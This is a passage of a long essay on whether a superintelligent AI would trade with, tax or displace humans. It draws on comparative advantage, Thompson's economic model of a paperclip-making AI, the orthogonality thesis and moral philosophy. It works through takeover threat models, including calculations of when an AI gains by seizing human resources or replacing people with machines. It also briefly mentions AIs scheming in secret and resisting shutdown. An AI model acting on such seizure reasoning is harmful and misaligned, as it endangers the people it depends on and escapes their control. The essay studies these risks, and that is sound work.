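You gain more by replacing Joe with the copy than by trading with him, unless the copy costs more than 60 widgets a day to run. Working harder would not help Joe much. If he doubled his output and the terms of trade stayed the same, you would still gain only 8 widgets a day from him, instead of 4.

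*Comparative Advantage and AI* says that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes each trader has the option of being left alone. The theorem shows that both can do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other, but it does not rule out that one of them would do better still by killing the other and taking their things.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses energy to show how lopsided the choice could be. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both sides gain, and the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one.

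If the person makes a hundred videos a day, trading for all of them saves the AI enough energy to make 50 more. Seizing the person's energy would let it make 50,000. On these figures, the AI should attempt a seizure even if its chance of success is only one in a thousand, provided that failure costs it no more than the day's trade. The post puts this threshold at one in fifty thousand, but that figure leaves out the trade the AI would give up. Either way, only a heavy penalty for failure, or goals that rule out theft, would make the AI keep trading.

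One possible objection is that countries with large armies trade with weaker neighbours all the time. According to the same post, though, hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone hundreds of times better. Most of a country's value also lies in its people and infrastructure, so an invading government would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure, as well as persuade its own elites and voters. In the energy example, by contrast, the person's resources are worth far more to the AI without the person.

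*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* changes Ricardo's model so that a dictator controls both England and Portugal. The dictator still divides the work between them efficiently, but whether the people of Portugal benefit depends on what the dictator wants. In the original model, a country that dislikes the terms can go back to making everything for itself, whereas under the dictator the alternative is death.

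Trade brings no gain when two parties' abilities are in exactly the same proportions, because neither has anything to specialise in. To keep trade worthwhile, Hall proposed in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* that we build robots whose minds differ enough from human ones that their relative skills differ too. Michael Anissimov, another writer on AI, called this "wildly naive" as a way to make AI safe. Hall replied in November 2009, in the Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?*, that no single solution would cover every problem AI brings, and that engineers should aim for competent machines, which understand what people want and act only where they understand the effects. That may be good advice, but it depends on what engineers put into the machine. A competent AI of this kind would leave Joe on his land mainly because people want it to, rather than for the 4 widgets.

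### Why humans don't trade with ants

A common reply to the idea that powerful AI will trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks those who say this are wrong to assume the reason is that ants have nothing humans want, or nothing humans couldn't simply take. She argues that ants could do a lot of work people would gladly pay for, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings, chasing off other insects and mending things in tiny spaces, and that people could get hardly any of this work by force.

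Grace estimates the cost of paying ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises the wage to $5 because ants foraging for themselves usually collect more than they eat. To estimate how much they could clear, she uses a colony of meat ants that takes about three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, or roughly 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could clean it for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

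These numbers are guesses, as Grace says. Carrying meat off a carcass differs from finding crumbs under tables, and the bandicoot colony may not have had a million ants. But $5 buys less than nine minutes of the human cleaner's time, and Grace chose sweeping as one of the tasks where ants have the least advantage. Her main claim, that ants could do work worth paying for, would hold even if the numbers were off by a fair amount.

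According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would offer in return. Ants may also lack the concepts, memory and stable identity needed to keep a bargain for five minutes. None of that applies to AI and humans, who can talk to each other. An AI might have ideas that no human could follow, but Grace doubts that this would matter much. Even with ants, it would help a lot if people could simply tell them where to go and promise not to kill them if they went.

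That message also shows that a bargain can be worth little to the weaker side. Grace imagines ants leaving a house at once in return for a plate of honey in the garden, for not being slaughtered, or for both. If they get only their lives, they do better than they would in a fight but worse than if the humans had left them alone. Similarly, a superintelligence that clearly told a city's residents to move out before it flooded their valley would treat them better than dam builders treat ants, but they would still lose their city.

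Grace acknowledges that ants have one advantage over humans dealing with AI, since ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. One could also object that a creature nobody can talk to is useless, so ants are a fair example of how the powerful treat the useless. Grace partly accepts this, but replies that even an unskilled creature can be of some use if it understands a request to move aside, and that people could lose all their power to AI well before they lost all their uses.

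Her critics think those uses would not last. Very few goals specifically require human bodies or minds, so an AI that kept people only for their labour would phase them out once it had something better. The strongest reply is that, for now, AI depends on people to build its chips, run its power stations and repair both, and nobody has shown in detail how it would end that dependence.

### The horse and the engine

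Horses could communicate with people well enough to follow instructions and do skilled work. They pulled ploughs and wagons and carried soldiers into battle, and they received food and shelter in return. The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, but by 1924 engines had replaced so many that fewer than two million were left. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed, let alone for breeding the next generation.

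Comparative advantage still held throughout. It guarantees that the less productive party could do something useful, but *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that it doesn't guarantee the work will pay enough to buy food. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, which is fairly hopeful about human work, also accepts that the theorem doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

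Joe's land makes the danger clearer. If a copy of you costs 20 widgets a day to run, its daily output of 64 widgets would cover a rent of up to 44. Joe earns 12 a day from his trade with you. If he rents his land, he can't match that rent and has to leave, even though trading with him is still profitable. If he has the same skills but owns the land, and the law protects him, he can rent it out for up to 44 widgets a day and live far better than he ever did by working.

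Tim Tyler raised the same worry in a comment on Hall's second post. He expected wages to fall to the cost of machines, leaving people unable to afford food or rent. Another reader answered that prices would fall too, and Tyler replied that the price of land would not. Tyler has the stronger argument about land, because competition for it from cheap, productive machines would raise rents.

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs have a better case than the example of the horse suggests. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses comparative advantage to answer technologists who are sure that AI will put many people out of work. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people won't be displaced as horses were, because they are far from perfect substitutes for AI and because they will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on things that other people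 make. It concedes that this argument is plausible but is not a mathematical deduction.

*What Will Remain for People to Do* gives three reasons why paid work might survive even if AI could do every task more productively. People may keep a comparative advantage in some tasks. Customers may prefer that a human do certain things. And people may insist on human moral judgment in some decisions, perhaps including how to sentence criminals. The last two reasons depend on humans having money to spend or authority to insist, so they are good reasons to expect work in an economy that humans own and govern, as they do today. But horses owned nothing, and a much stronger AI would need some reason to let humans keep what they own.

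### Bees and baboons

Some weak species do well alongside strong ones without bargaining. Humans could wipe out honeybees, but bees pollinate crops and would be hard to replace, so people house and protect them. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists' leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away.

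A dead colony pollinates nothing, so anyone who wants the pollination has a reason to keep the bees alive, even without any threat from them. The wolves' hunting also depends on living geladas, but geladas are not helpless against a wolf and the gap between the two species is small, so bees are the better test of a large gap. They show that a party with no power to punish can still do well if the stronger one needs something that only a living partner can provide.

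The bee's case also shows that the stronger side sets the terms. Beekeepers take the honey, and most look after their bees to the extent that it pays. This would change if someone invented a cheaper pollinator. Optimists can fairly reply that greater intelligence reveals new benefits as well as new substitutes. Until people understood pollination, they had little reason to protect bees for it, and a superintelligence might find uses for humans that no human has thought of. It might also find a replacement for humans, as people replaced horses with engines. Intelligence makes both discoveries easier, and neither the bee's case nor the horse's shows which is more likely for humans.

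### A superintelligence that taxes

The economist Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in November 2025) gives the most systematic argument that self-interest would restrain a very powerful AI. His superintelligence puts no weight on human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson removes the humans' protections one by one and asks at each stage whether the AI would take everything.

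At first humans can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity or computing power. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it. It therefore buys zinc if it expects humans to punish theft. Humans will do so only if punishing the AI is less bad for them than putting up with the theft. They may leave minor thefts unpunished, just as societies tolerate some petty crime.

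In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to neighbouring territory controlled by equally strong rivals. If the AI takes everything, people leave, so a patient AI takes less to keep them there. Thompson calls this a market for theft. This restrains the AI only if the rivals don't collude and at least one of them would take less than the local AI.

Then he also removes the exit, so one AI rules everyone. It still has a reason for restraint, because people who lose all their zinc this year have no reason to produce much next year. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a settled ruler taxes his subjects, while a roving bandit would take everything they have. Olson called the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

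Thompson's condition can be written with four quantities. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets in each year after that, and *T* what it gets every year if it only taxes. Let *d* be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). The AI therefore taxes if

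*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

This condition has the same form as the one for the two firms, with the humans' lost output in place of deliberate punishment. In an invented example where seizing everything brings 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards, while taxing brings 40 a year, *d* must be at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet the condition easily, because software that can back itself up has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI of that sort would also have less reason to leave people anything.

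The restraint in this model falls well short of cooperation. Once humans can't punish the AI, it never pays for zinc, whether or not it has rivals, because moderate theft brings in more than trade. People end up worse off than if the AI had left them alone. Thompson acknowledges that his reasoning also applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and schooling to the extent that they raised output, much as a beekeeper looks after a hive.

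In Thompson's last version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. He borrows the answer from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if *d*, which now measures how willing it is to wait for the delivery, is at least the value of ignoring humans divided by the value of the zinc it could buy. If ignoring them is worth 8 and the zinc 10, *d* must be at least 0.8. If the AI is less patient than that, it ignores people and they go on living at subsistence.

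This is the only version without enforceable penalties in which people get a real bargain, and that bargain depends on their being able to withhold their work. Thompson lets the AI steal, trade or walk away, but not use threats to make people produce a surplus. An AI strong enough to run the slave economy he describes could presumably do that.

### When the AI no longer needs people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient. But in every version, the AI's income from zinc depends on what humans produce, and the AI can't replace them. In a footnote, he argues from comparative advantage that the AI's processing power would be better spent on interstellar engineering than on making zinc. The problem with Joe applies here too, because the AI could also build simple machines to make the zinc and put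 them where the humans are.

Adding this option to his formula changes the result. Suppose that after removing the humans, the AI can run machines on their land that bring in *R* a year after upkeep. *R* then replaces *s*, and the AI spares the humans only if *d* is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *R*). With *S* at 100, *T* at 40 and *R* at 50, *d* would have to be at least 1.2. Since *d* is always below 1, the AI would remove the humans however patient it was. The same holds whenever machines would bring in at least as much as taxing the humans.

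Patience can even make things worse for the weaker side. Suppose that clearing Joe off his land takes 1,000 widgets once, and that running a copy of yourself in his place takes 40 a day. The copy nets 24 widgets a day, 20 more than trading with Joe, so you recover the 1,000 widgets after 50 days. Someone who cared only about this week would leave Joe where he is, but a long-lived AI would have good reason to invest in doing without people.

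How much Thompson's argument protects people therefore depends on whether AI becomes powerful before it becomes self-sufficient. While an AI still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories, it would harm itself by ruining those people, so by his reasoning it has a real motive for restraint. People could use that period to set up lasting safeguards, and once these were secure, comparative advantage would again lead to trade on decent terms. If AI became powerful and self-sufficient at the same time, there would be no such period.

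Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly, in his conclusion. He says it would have little reason to steal, but its projects could still do people great harm, as pollution does. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, following Ronald Coase's argument that parties can bargain their way out of such harms when the costs of bargaining are low enough. The greater the harm, the more people would be willing to pay. But they can only pay with something the AI wants, and he has just supposed that it doesn't need anything they have. The ants in Hawking's valley have the same problem, since they have nothing the engineers building the dam could use. *Comparative Advantage and AI* notes that, for a party without leverage, a Coasean bargain can amount to no more than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

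## Whether intelligence brings moral concern

Hume's helpless creatures could rely only on their neighbours' compassion. People with nothing to offer a self-sufficient AI would be in the same position, and some optimists expect the AI's intelligence to make it compassionate. Their usual reasoning is the argument from moral insight.

1. There are moral truths, for example that it is wrong to cause needless suffering.
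2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more of these truths it will find.
3. Whoever sees a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. So a very intelligent agent will treat others well, including those too weak to reward or punish it.

The idea that intelligence brings moral concern goes back to Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Protagoras* that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) trace the idea from Socrates to recent work on AI, including a prediction that AI systems will converge on certain moral systems.

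The example of the hospital town does not refute this argument. A defender can say that people drain meadows because they are only moderately intelligent and understand moral truths poorly, and that a much more intelligent agent would treat humans better than humans treat voles. Critics therefore have to dispute the argument's premises.

### Whether there is anything to find

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent rejected it or leaned against it. The first premise is therefore respectable but far from settled. If it is false, an AI cannot discover how it ought to treat people, because there is no fact about this that is independent of what anyone thinks or feels.

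Moral realists often compare morality with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch a prime number, yet clever people find out a lot about primes. Realists say it would be odd if a mind that could reason about everything else could not reason about what is worth doing.

The problem with this comparison is that strange aims may never lead a person into a contradiction, as a wrong sum eventually will. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about pain and pleasure on every day of his future except Tuesdays. On Tuesdays he suffers like anyone else, but beforehand he would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. He makes no factual mistake, and however carefully he plans, he will find no inconsistency to correct.

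Parfit thought that the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. A realist can object that this definition is too narrow, and that a truly intelligent person would see that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday. That may be right, but it only changes which agents we should call intelligent, and a machine that planned very well but was blind to moral reasons could still do harm, such as flooding a valley.

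The argument also assumes that what is right would be good for humans. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most important decisions to AIs that change their values as they reason about ethics. He accepts that these AIs might reach conclusions people find alien, and suggests a deal in which human values govern the nearby part of space while the AIs use the distant parts to produce as much value as possible. Conflict could also arise on Earth. An AI that decided a pig's pain matters as much as a person's would have a reason to close the slaughterhouses, even if most people wanted them open.

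### Hume and Kant on what moves people

Even if an AI finds out that draining the meadow is wrong, it might still drain it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but that only a desire can move them to act. A surveyor who learns that a bulldozer will crush a nest has a motive to move the road only if she already cares about birds, or about something else that the nest affects. Hume even claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On his view, a superintelligence could understand bird suffering better than any ornithologist does and still choose to destroy the nest.

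Immanuel Kant thought that reason could supply a motive by itself. A rational agent can ask whether everyone could act on the principle it is about to follow. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man considers borrowing money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The man therefore cannot consistently want his principle to be universal. Kant held that seeing this gives the man a motive to be honest, whatever else he wants.

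Kant would have disagreed with Hume about the imagined species that is too weak to resist humans. Because the creatures can reason, he would have held that people owe them the same respect they owe one another, however weak the creatures are.

Kant also held that people have no duties to animals themselves, and he objected to cruelty because it makes people harsher towards other humans. An optimist could use this view to answer the animal argument. Voles fall outside morality because they can't reason, but humans can, so a rational superintelligence would have to respect humans even though humans owe nothing to voles. A serious drawback of this reply is that it requires thinking the town did the voles no wrong. Later Kantians, including Christine Korsgaard, have argued that Kant was mistaken about animals. The reply would also be of little use if a superintelligence thought human reasoning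 too weak to count.

Kant thought that people often follow their desires instead of reason, and that only a perfectly rational will would always act rightly. Bentham's Bulldog, who is far more hopeful than most about moral reasoning in AIs, says that people often keep doing things they have come to believe are wrong. Before AIs take over important decisions, he wants strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming, a record of good low-stakes decisions, and proof that they are good at philosophy. This suggests that he does not think intelligence alone is enough to make AIs act well.

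The prediction of moral convergence that Myers and Everett mention draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive morality from consistency. Gewirth argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, so it must claim a right to them. It can base this claim only on being an agent with purposes. Other agents have purposes too, so it contradicts itself unless it grants them the same right.

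The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. An AI may need electricity and go to great lengths to keep it without thinking that anyone who cuts the power has wronged it. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency does not require it to grant one to others.

### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reason extends the concern for relatives and friends that evolution gave humans and many other social animals. People who live in groups have to justify their actions with reasons that others could accept, and any such reason treats one person's interests as counting no more than another's. Once people accept this within their village, they can ask why it shouldn't also apply to people outside it, then to foreigners, and eventually to animals. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because someone who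 steps on may travel further than they intended.

Singer's argument serves the optimist better than the one from moral insight, because it needs reason only to extend the sympathy people already have, not to create it. Even Hume could accept that reason does this. But relying on existing sympathy limits how far the argument applies to other minds, since reasoning can't extend concern in a mind that has none. A very powerful mind might also never have to justify itself to others, and without that pressure it may not start reasoning this way at all.

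Singer himself allowed that some people never begin reasoning about ethics. He ended *Practical Ethics* (1979) by accepting that morally indefensible behaviour is not always irrational. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he came closer to the view that reason shows everyone's good to matter equally. But someone who admits to being selfish and asks nobody to approve remains a hard case for him.

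### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. He claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, a mind far above human level could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complicated goals, and a brilliant mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay brilliant for long.

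Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate people on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also never form those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. The last possibility is the least persuasive, because it is hard to see how something could plan towards an end without anything like a desire for it. The first two seem sound, and either is enough for the thesis to hold without Hume's theory.

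People use the thesis in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a mind can combine great intelligence with strange or cruel goals, but a clever mind could still have a 99% chance of having kind goals. In the strong form, intelligence makes no goal more likely than any other, so a clever mind must be as likely to have kind goals as a dull one.

Bostrom's arguments support the weak form, and he adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the danger of hostile AI because they defend the weak form and then draw conclusions that need the strong one. This criticism is fair, but refuting the strong form would not establish much either. If greater intelligence raised the chance of kind goals from 2 percent to 10 percent, the strong form would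 be false and the outlook would still be grim.

The weak form also counts against some pessimists. LessWrong's article contrasts it with claims that all AIs must end up alike, such as the claim that every AI would reject a silly goal and come to value all sapient life, or that every AI would end up caring only about its own survival. If almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible, both claims are false.

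### Aaronson's large angle

Most objections to the orthogonality thesis are objections to its strong form. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he denies that such cases are normal, and thinks somebody usually has to make an effort to separate intelligence from good goals so far. He replaces orthogonality with his "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which holds that intelligence and good goals point in rather different directions but are not at right angles.

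His evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them. He credits it with widening empathy and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He finds it hard to believe that an AI could master moral philosophy better than any human in order to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own instructions, though he admits that this is possible.

Aaronson also treats the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis. He writes that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted smarter people, and that most professors who supported the Nazis were second-rate. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. But if good morals attract smart people, then morality brings intelligence to a country, and he needs to show the reverse. Many of the scientists he lists were also Jews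 whom the Nazis had driven out, so they had reason to oppose the Nazis regardless of their intelligence.

The evidence from education is stronger, but it comes from humans, who nearly all start out with some sympathy for others. It fits Singer's account, in which reasoning extends existing concern, at least as well as the idea that intelligence produces concern. In a 2025 post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they had and that the least he could do was update. In the same post, he announced that he would debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares.

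### The builder of titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument from human experience in their book's online supplement, on a page titled *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*. They agree that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but they regard this as a fact about humans that need not hold for other minds.

Their example is an AI whose one overriding goal is to build tiny titanium cubes. As it gets smarter, it gets better at building cubes. If it could rewrite itself to value friendship and justice instead, it would judge the change only by how many cubes would result. If it expects a billion cubes from keeping its goal and a thousand from changing it, it will keep the goal. Understanding friendship better would only make these estimates more accurate.

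*Orthogonality* explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think an intelligent machine could choose its actions by how many titanium cubes they produce. A person who had to sell titanium cubes to feed a family would work out how to make them, even if they found cubes boring. A machine could do the same calculations and act directly on the results, without needing a family or a wage to motivate it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could get top marks in a written ethics exam and still take the action that led to the most cubes, even when it knew that another was more moral.

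*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* argues against the optimistic view that a clever agent will correct a silly goal the way it corrects a false belief. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. An AI that notices its desire to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change it, because the desire leads to very tall cheesecakes, which is what the AI wants.

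Agents can also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may wish not to crave cigarettes, and an AI might likewise wish it had different preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these wishes to be strange too, so an AI's goals might shift as it got smarter, but not towards those of a maturing human. They think an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to care about it either.

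Bostrom lists some cases in which an agent would have reason to change its final goals. It might want to become compassionate, or to drop a value that took up a lot of storage and would hardly ever affect a decision. In the most interesting case, an agent loses good deals because nobody trusts it. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect its mind to confirm the change. A purely selfish AI could thus reason its way to something like a conscience, much as Hall hoped. But it would have reason to do so only for partners whose deals were worth having, so people with nothing to offer could not count on it.

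### Minds with many drives

The cube builder keeps its goal because it has no other standard for judging whether to change it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect real AIs to have a giant mix of weird drives that sometimes compete, and Aaronson also thinks that powerful AIs may have partial or malleable goals. An agent with such a mix of drives would have to settle conflicts among them, and its goals could change in the process.

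Humans are such agents. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a person can go from not caring about slavery, because it happens to other people, to deciding that it matters, and that this seems to be a change in whom the person ultimately cares about, not just a change in strategy. So the cube example shows only that a clever mind *could* keep a pointless goal forever, which is the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. It is a poor model of how a mind with mixed motives develops.

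*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* defends a pessimistic view of whether intelligence brings moral concern. A person torn between spite and harmony may choose harmony as they grow wiser, because they already wanted it. An AI might instead be torn between a drive that makes it feed users' delusions and a drive that makes it invent facts. It would choose between them based on its other drives, which might be just as odd. The piece adds that a serial killer who became cleverer and more disciplined would probably be more dangerous.

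This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reflection leads to kindness from every starting point. It does much less to show that reflection would make an already somewhat kind AI less kind, though Yudkowsky and Soares suspect it would. They expect an AI with an impulse of curiosity to replace it with calculations of what information is worth, unless it happens to be fond of the impulse, and they fear the same would happen to kindness. But a mind that cared a little about people and disliked arbitrary distinctions might widen its concern, as Singer describes. The outcome depends on which drives training gives the AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the orthogonality thesis does not cover that question.

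### Empathy without moral truth

Sumner's fuller defence, in his interview for Doom Debates, follows Rorty and so does not depend on moral truths that any intelligent mind could discover. Rorty thought moral progress happened when people learned to see strangers as like themselves, mainly through sad stories, novels and journalism. He thought this did more good than any discovery of moral principles. Sumner adds that greater intelligence widens empathy.

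This version avoids the dispute over realism, but it relies heavily on the assumption that grasping what others feel leads to caring about it. Rorty's account does little to support that assumption, because the people in it already have feelings that a sad story can stir. McCluskey, writing on his blog Bayesian Investor in July 2025, suggested that moral circles widen partly because people resolve conflicts between principles they already hold. For example, growing wealth has made people less dependent on animals as cheap resources, and dealing with more strangers has given them more reason to look cooperative by protecting animals. If he is right, changed circumstances made people more concerned about animals, and they need not have become more perceptive.

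McCluskey objected that psychopaths can empathise but usually don't. McCluskey's evidence for this was weak, but published experiments largely support the claim. In 2013 the neuroscientist Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of hands touching one another, gently or painfully. Brain regions that are active when a person feels such a touch responded less in the offenders than in the others. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders could apparently empathise when asked but did so less of their own accord.

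Psychologists disagree more about whether psychopaths fully understand right and wrong. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopathic inmates had trouble telling moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a version of the task that made it harder to give answers just to look good. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ did, among other things. So intelligence helped these men recognise moral wrongs, but it had not kept them from committing crimes.

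Psychopaths do lack the habit of empathising without being asked, as Sumner could reply, but this does not appear to be a matter of intelligence. In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found no significant link between psychopathy and general mental ability. A better reply is that Sumner is defending a tendency, and psychopaths are rare. Among people with ordinary feelings, greater intelligence may well bring greater concern, as the Swedish figures on charity suggest. An AI, however, may not have ordinary feelings, and psychopaths show that an agent without them can understand others without being concerned for them.

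### What people expect of clever machines

Most people seem to share Sumner's intuition. The psychologists Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain to test whether people infer good morals from high intelligence alone. Participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or, in some studies, a man called Tom. The studies separated moral competence, which includes knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, which includes wanting to help and to avoid harm.

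In one study, 362 people rated either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, first at a very low level of intelligence and then after a breakthrough had made the character vastly more intelligent. The breakthrough was in machine learning for OmegaAI and in medicine for Tom. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both, which is reasonable, since a more intelligent agent should be better at predicting harm. But ratings of moral motivation also rose, and they rose more for OmegaAI (about 1.75 points) than for Tom (about 0.8).

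In another study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how such a breakthrough would change the agent. Participants expected both to become more morally motivated, this time by about the same amount. Although they also expected both to become more trustworthy, they thought both would become more dangerous.

These studies measure what people believe, and a widespread belief can be correct. Myers and Everett call this one a "moral illusion", but they accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgments better. They attribute this largely to developers' efforts to make the systems behave well, and say that a capable model without that training does not show the same agreement. Participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's makers would want it to behave well, which could explain some of the ratings but not why they expected better motives from Tom. Myers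 and Everett mainly worry that people who credit intelligence with the good behaviour will see less need for the safety work that produces it.

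## How humans have treated other animals

The hospital town example is hypothetical, so it illustrates the claim that humans override the interests of animals in their way but isn't evidence for it. Humans' actual treatment of animals over the past 50,000 years or so has been mixed. People wiped out most of the largest land mammals, and they now kill almost 88 billion farmed land animals a year. They have also brought back whales and gorillas that they had nearly exterminated.

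### The loss of large mammals

Fifty thousand years ago, giant ground sloths lived in the Americas and a marsupial the size of a rhinoceros lived in Australia. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing at least a tonne from this period. Only 11 survived to the year 1000, including three species of elephant, four species of rhinoceros, the hippopotamus and the giraffe.

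The pattern of the losses suggests that humans caused them. A change in climate can't easily explain why large animals disappeared everywhere from the Arctic to the tropics while plants and small animals in the same places mostly survived. The losses also came at different times on different continents, and the largest species repeatedly vanished after people arrived or became more numerous. Svenning and colleagues found little support for climate as a major cause, though they acknowledge that the question is still controversial. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) had reached a similar conclusion by comparing losses country by country.

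Hunters may not have known that they were driving Australia's large animals to extinction. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* reports that the animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, or some 500 human generations later. If the decline was gradual, no hunter would have noticed it. This fits the premise that humans harm animals without ill will, and it shows that they could do so with spears and fire.

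### Livestock, farmland and roads

Farming changed the balance much further. Livestock and pets make up 59 percent of the total weight of the world's mammals, humans 36 percent and wild mammals 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

Researchers calculated these figures by multiplying the number of animals in each species by their average weight. They had global counts for only about 6 percent of wild land species, though these include most of the heavy and numerous ones, and they used a statistical model for the rest. Other scientists extrapolated from local densities and got 55 million tonnes for 158 wild species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, call that estimate unreasonably high. Even if it were right, wild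 mammals would make up only about 8 percent of the total.

Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated animals combined. Since then, the weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half, while the combined weight of humans and domesticated animals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. The historical figures rely on limited data, but the change is far larger than the uncertainty.

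Humans have also changed the land that animals live on. *Destructive by nature?* cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's land was wild in 1700 and only a quarter in 2000. Livestock production now takes up more than a quarter of the land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. In 2016 the ecologist Pierre Ibisch and colleagues mapped the effect of roads. About 80 percent of the land was still more than a kilometre from a road, but roads had cut this area into about 600,000 pieces, more than half of them smaller than a square kilometre.

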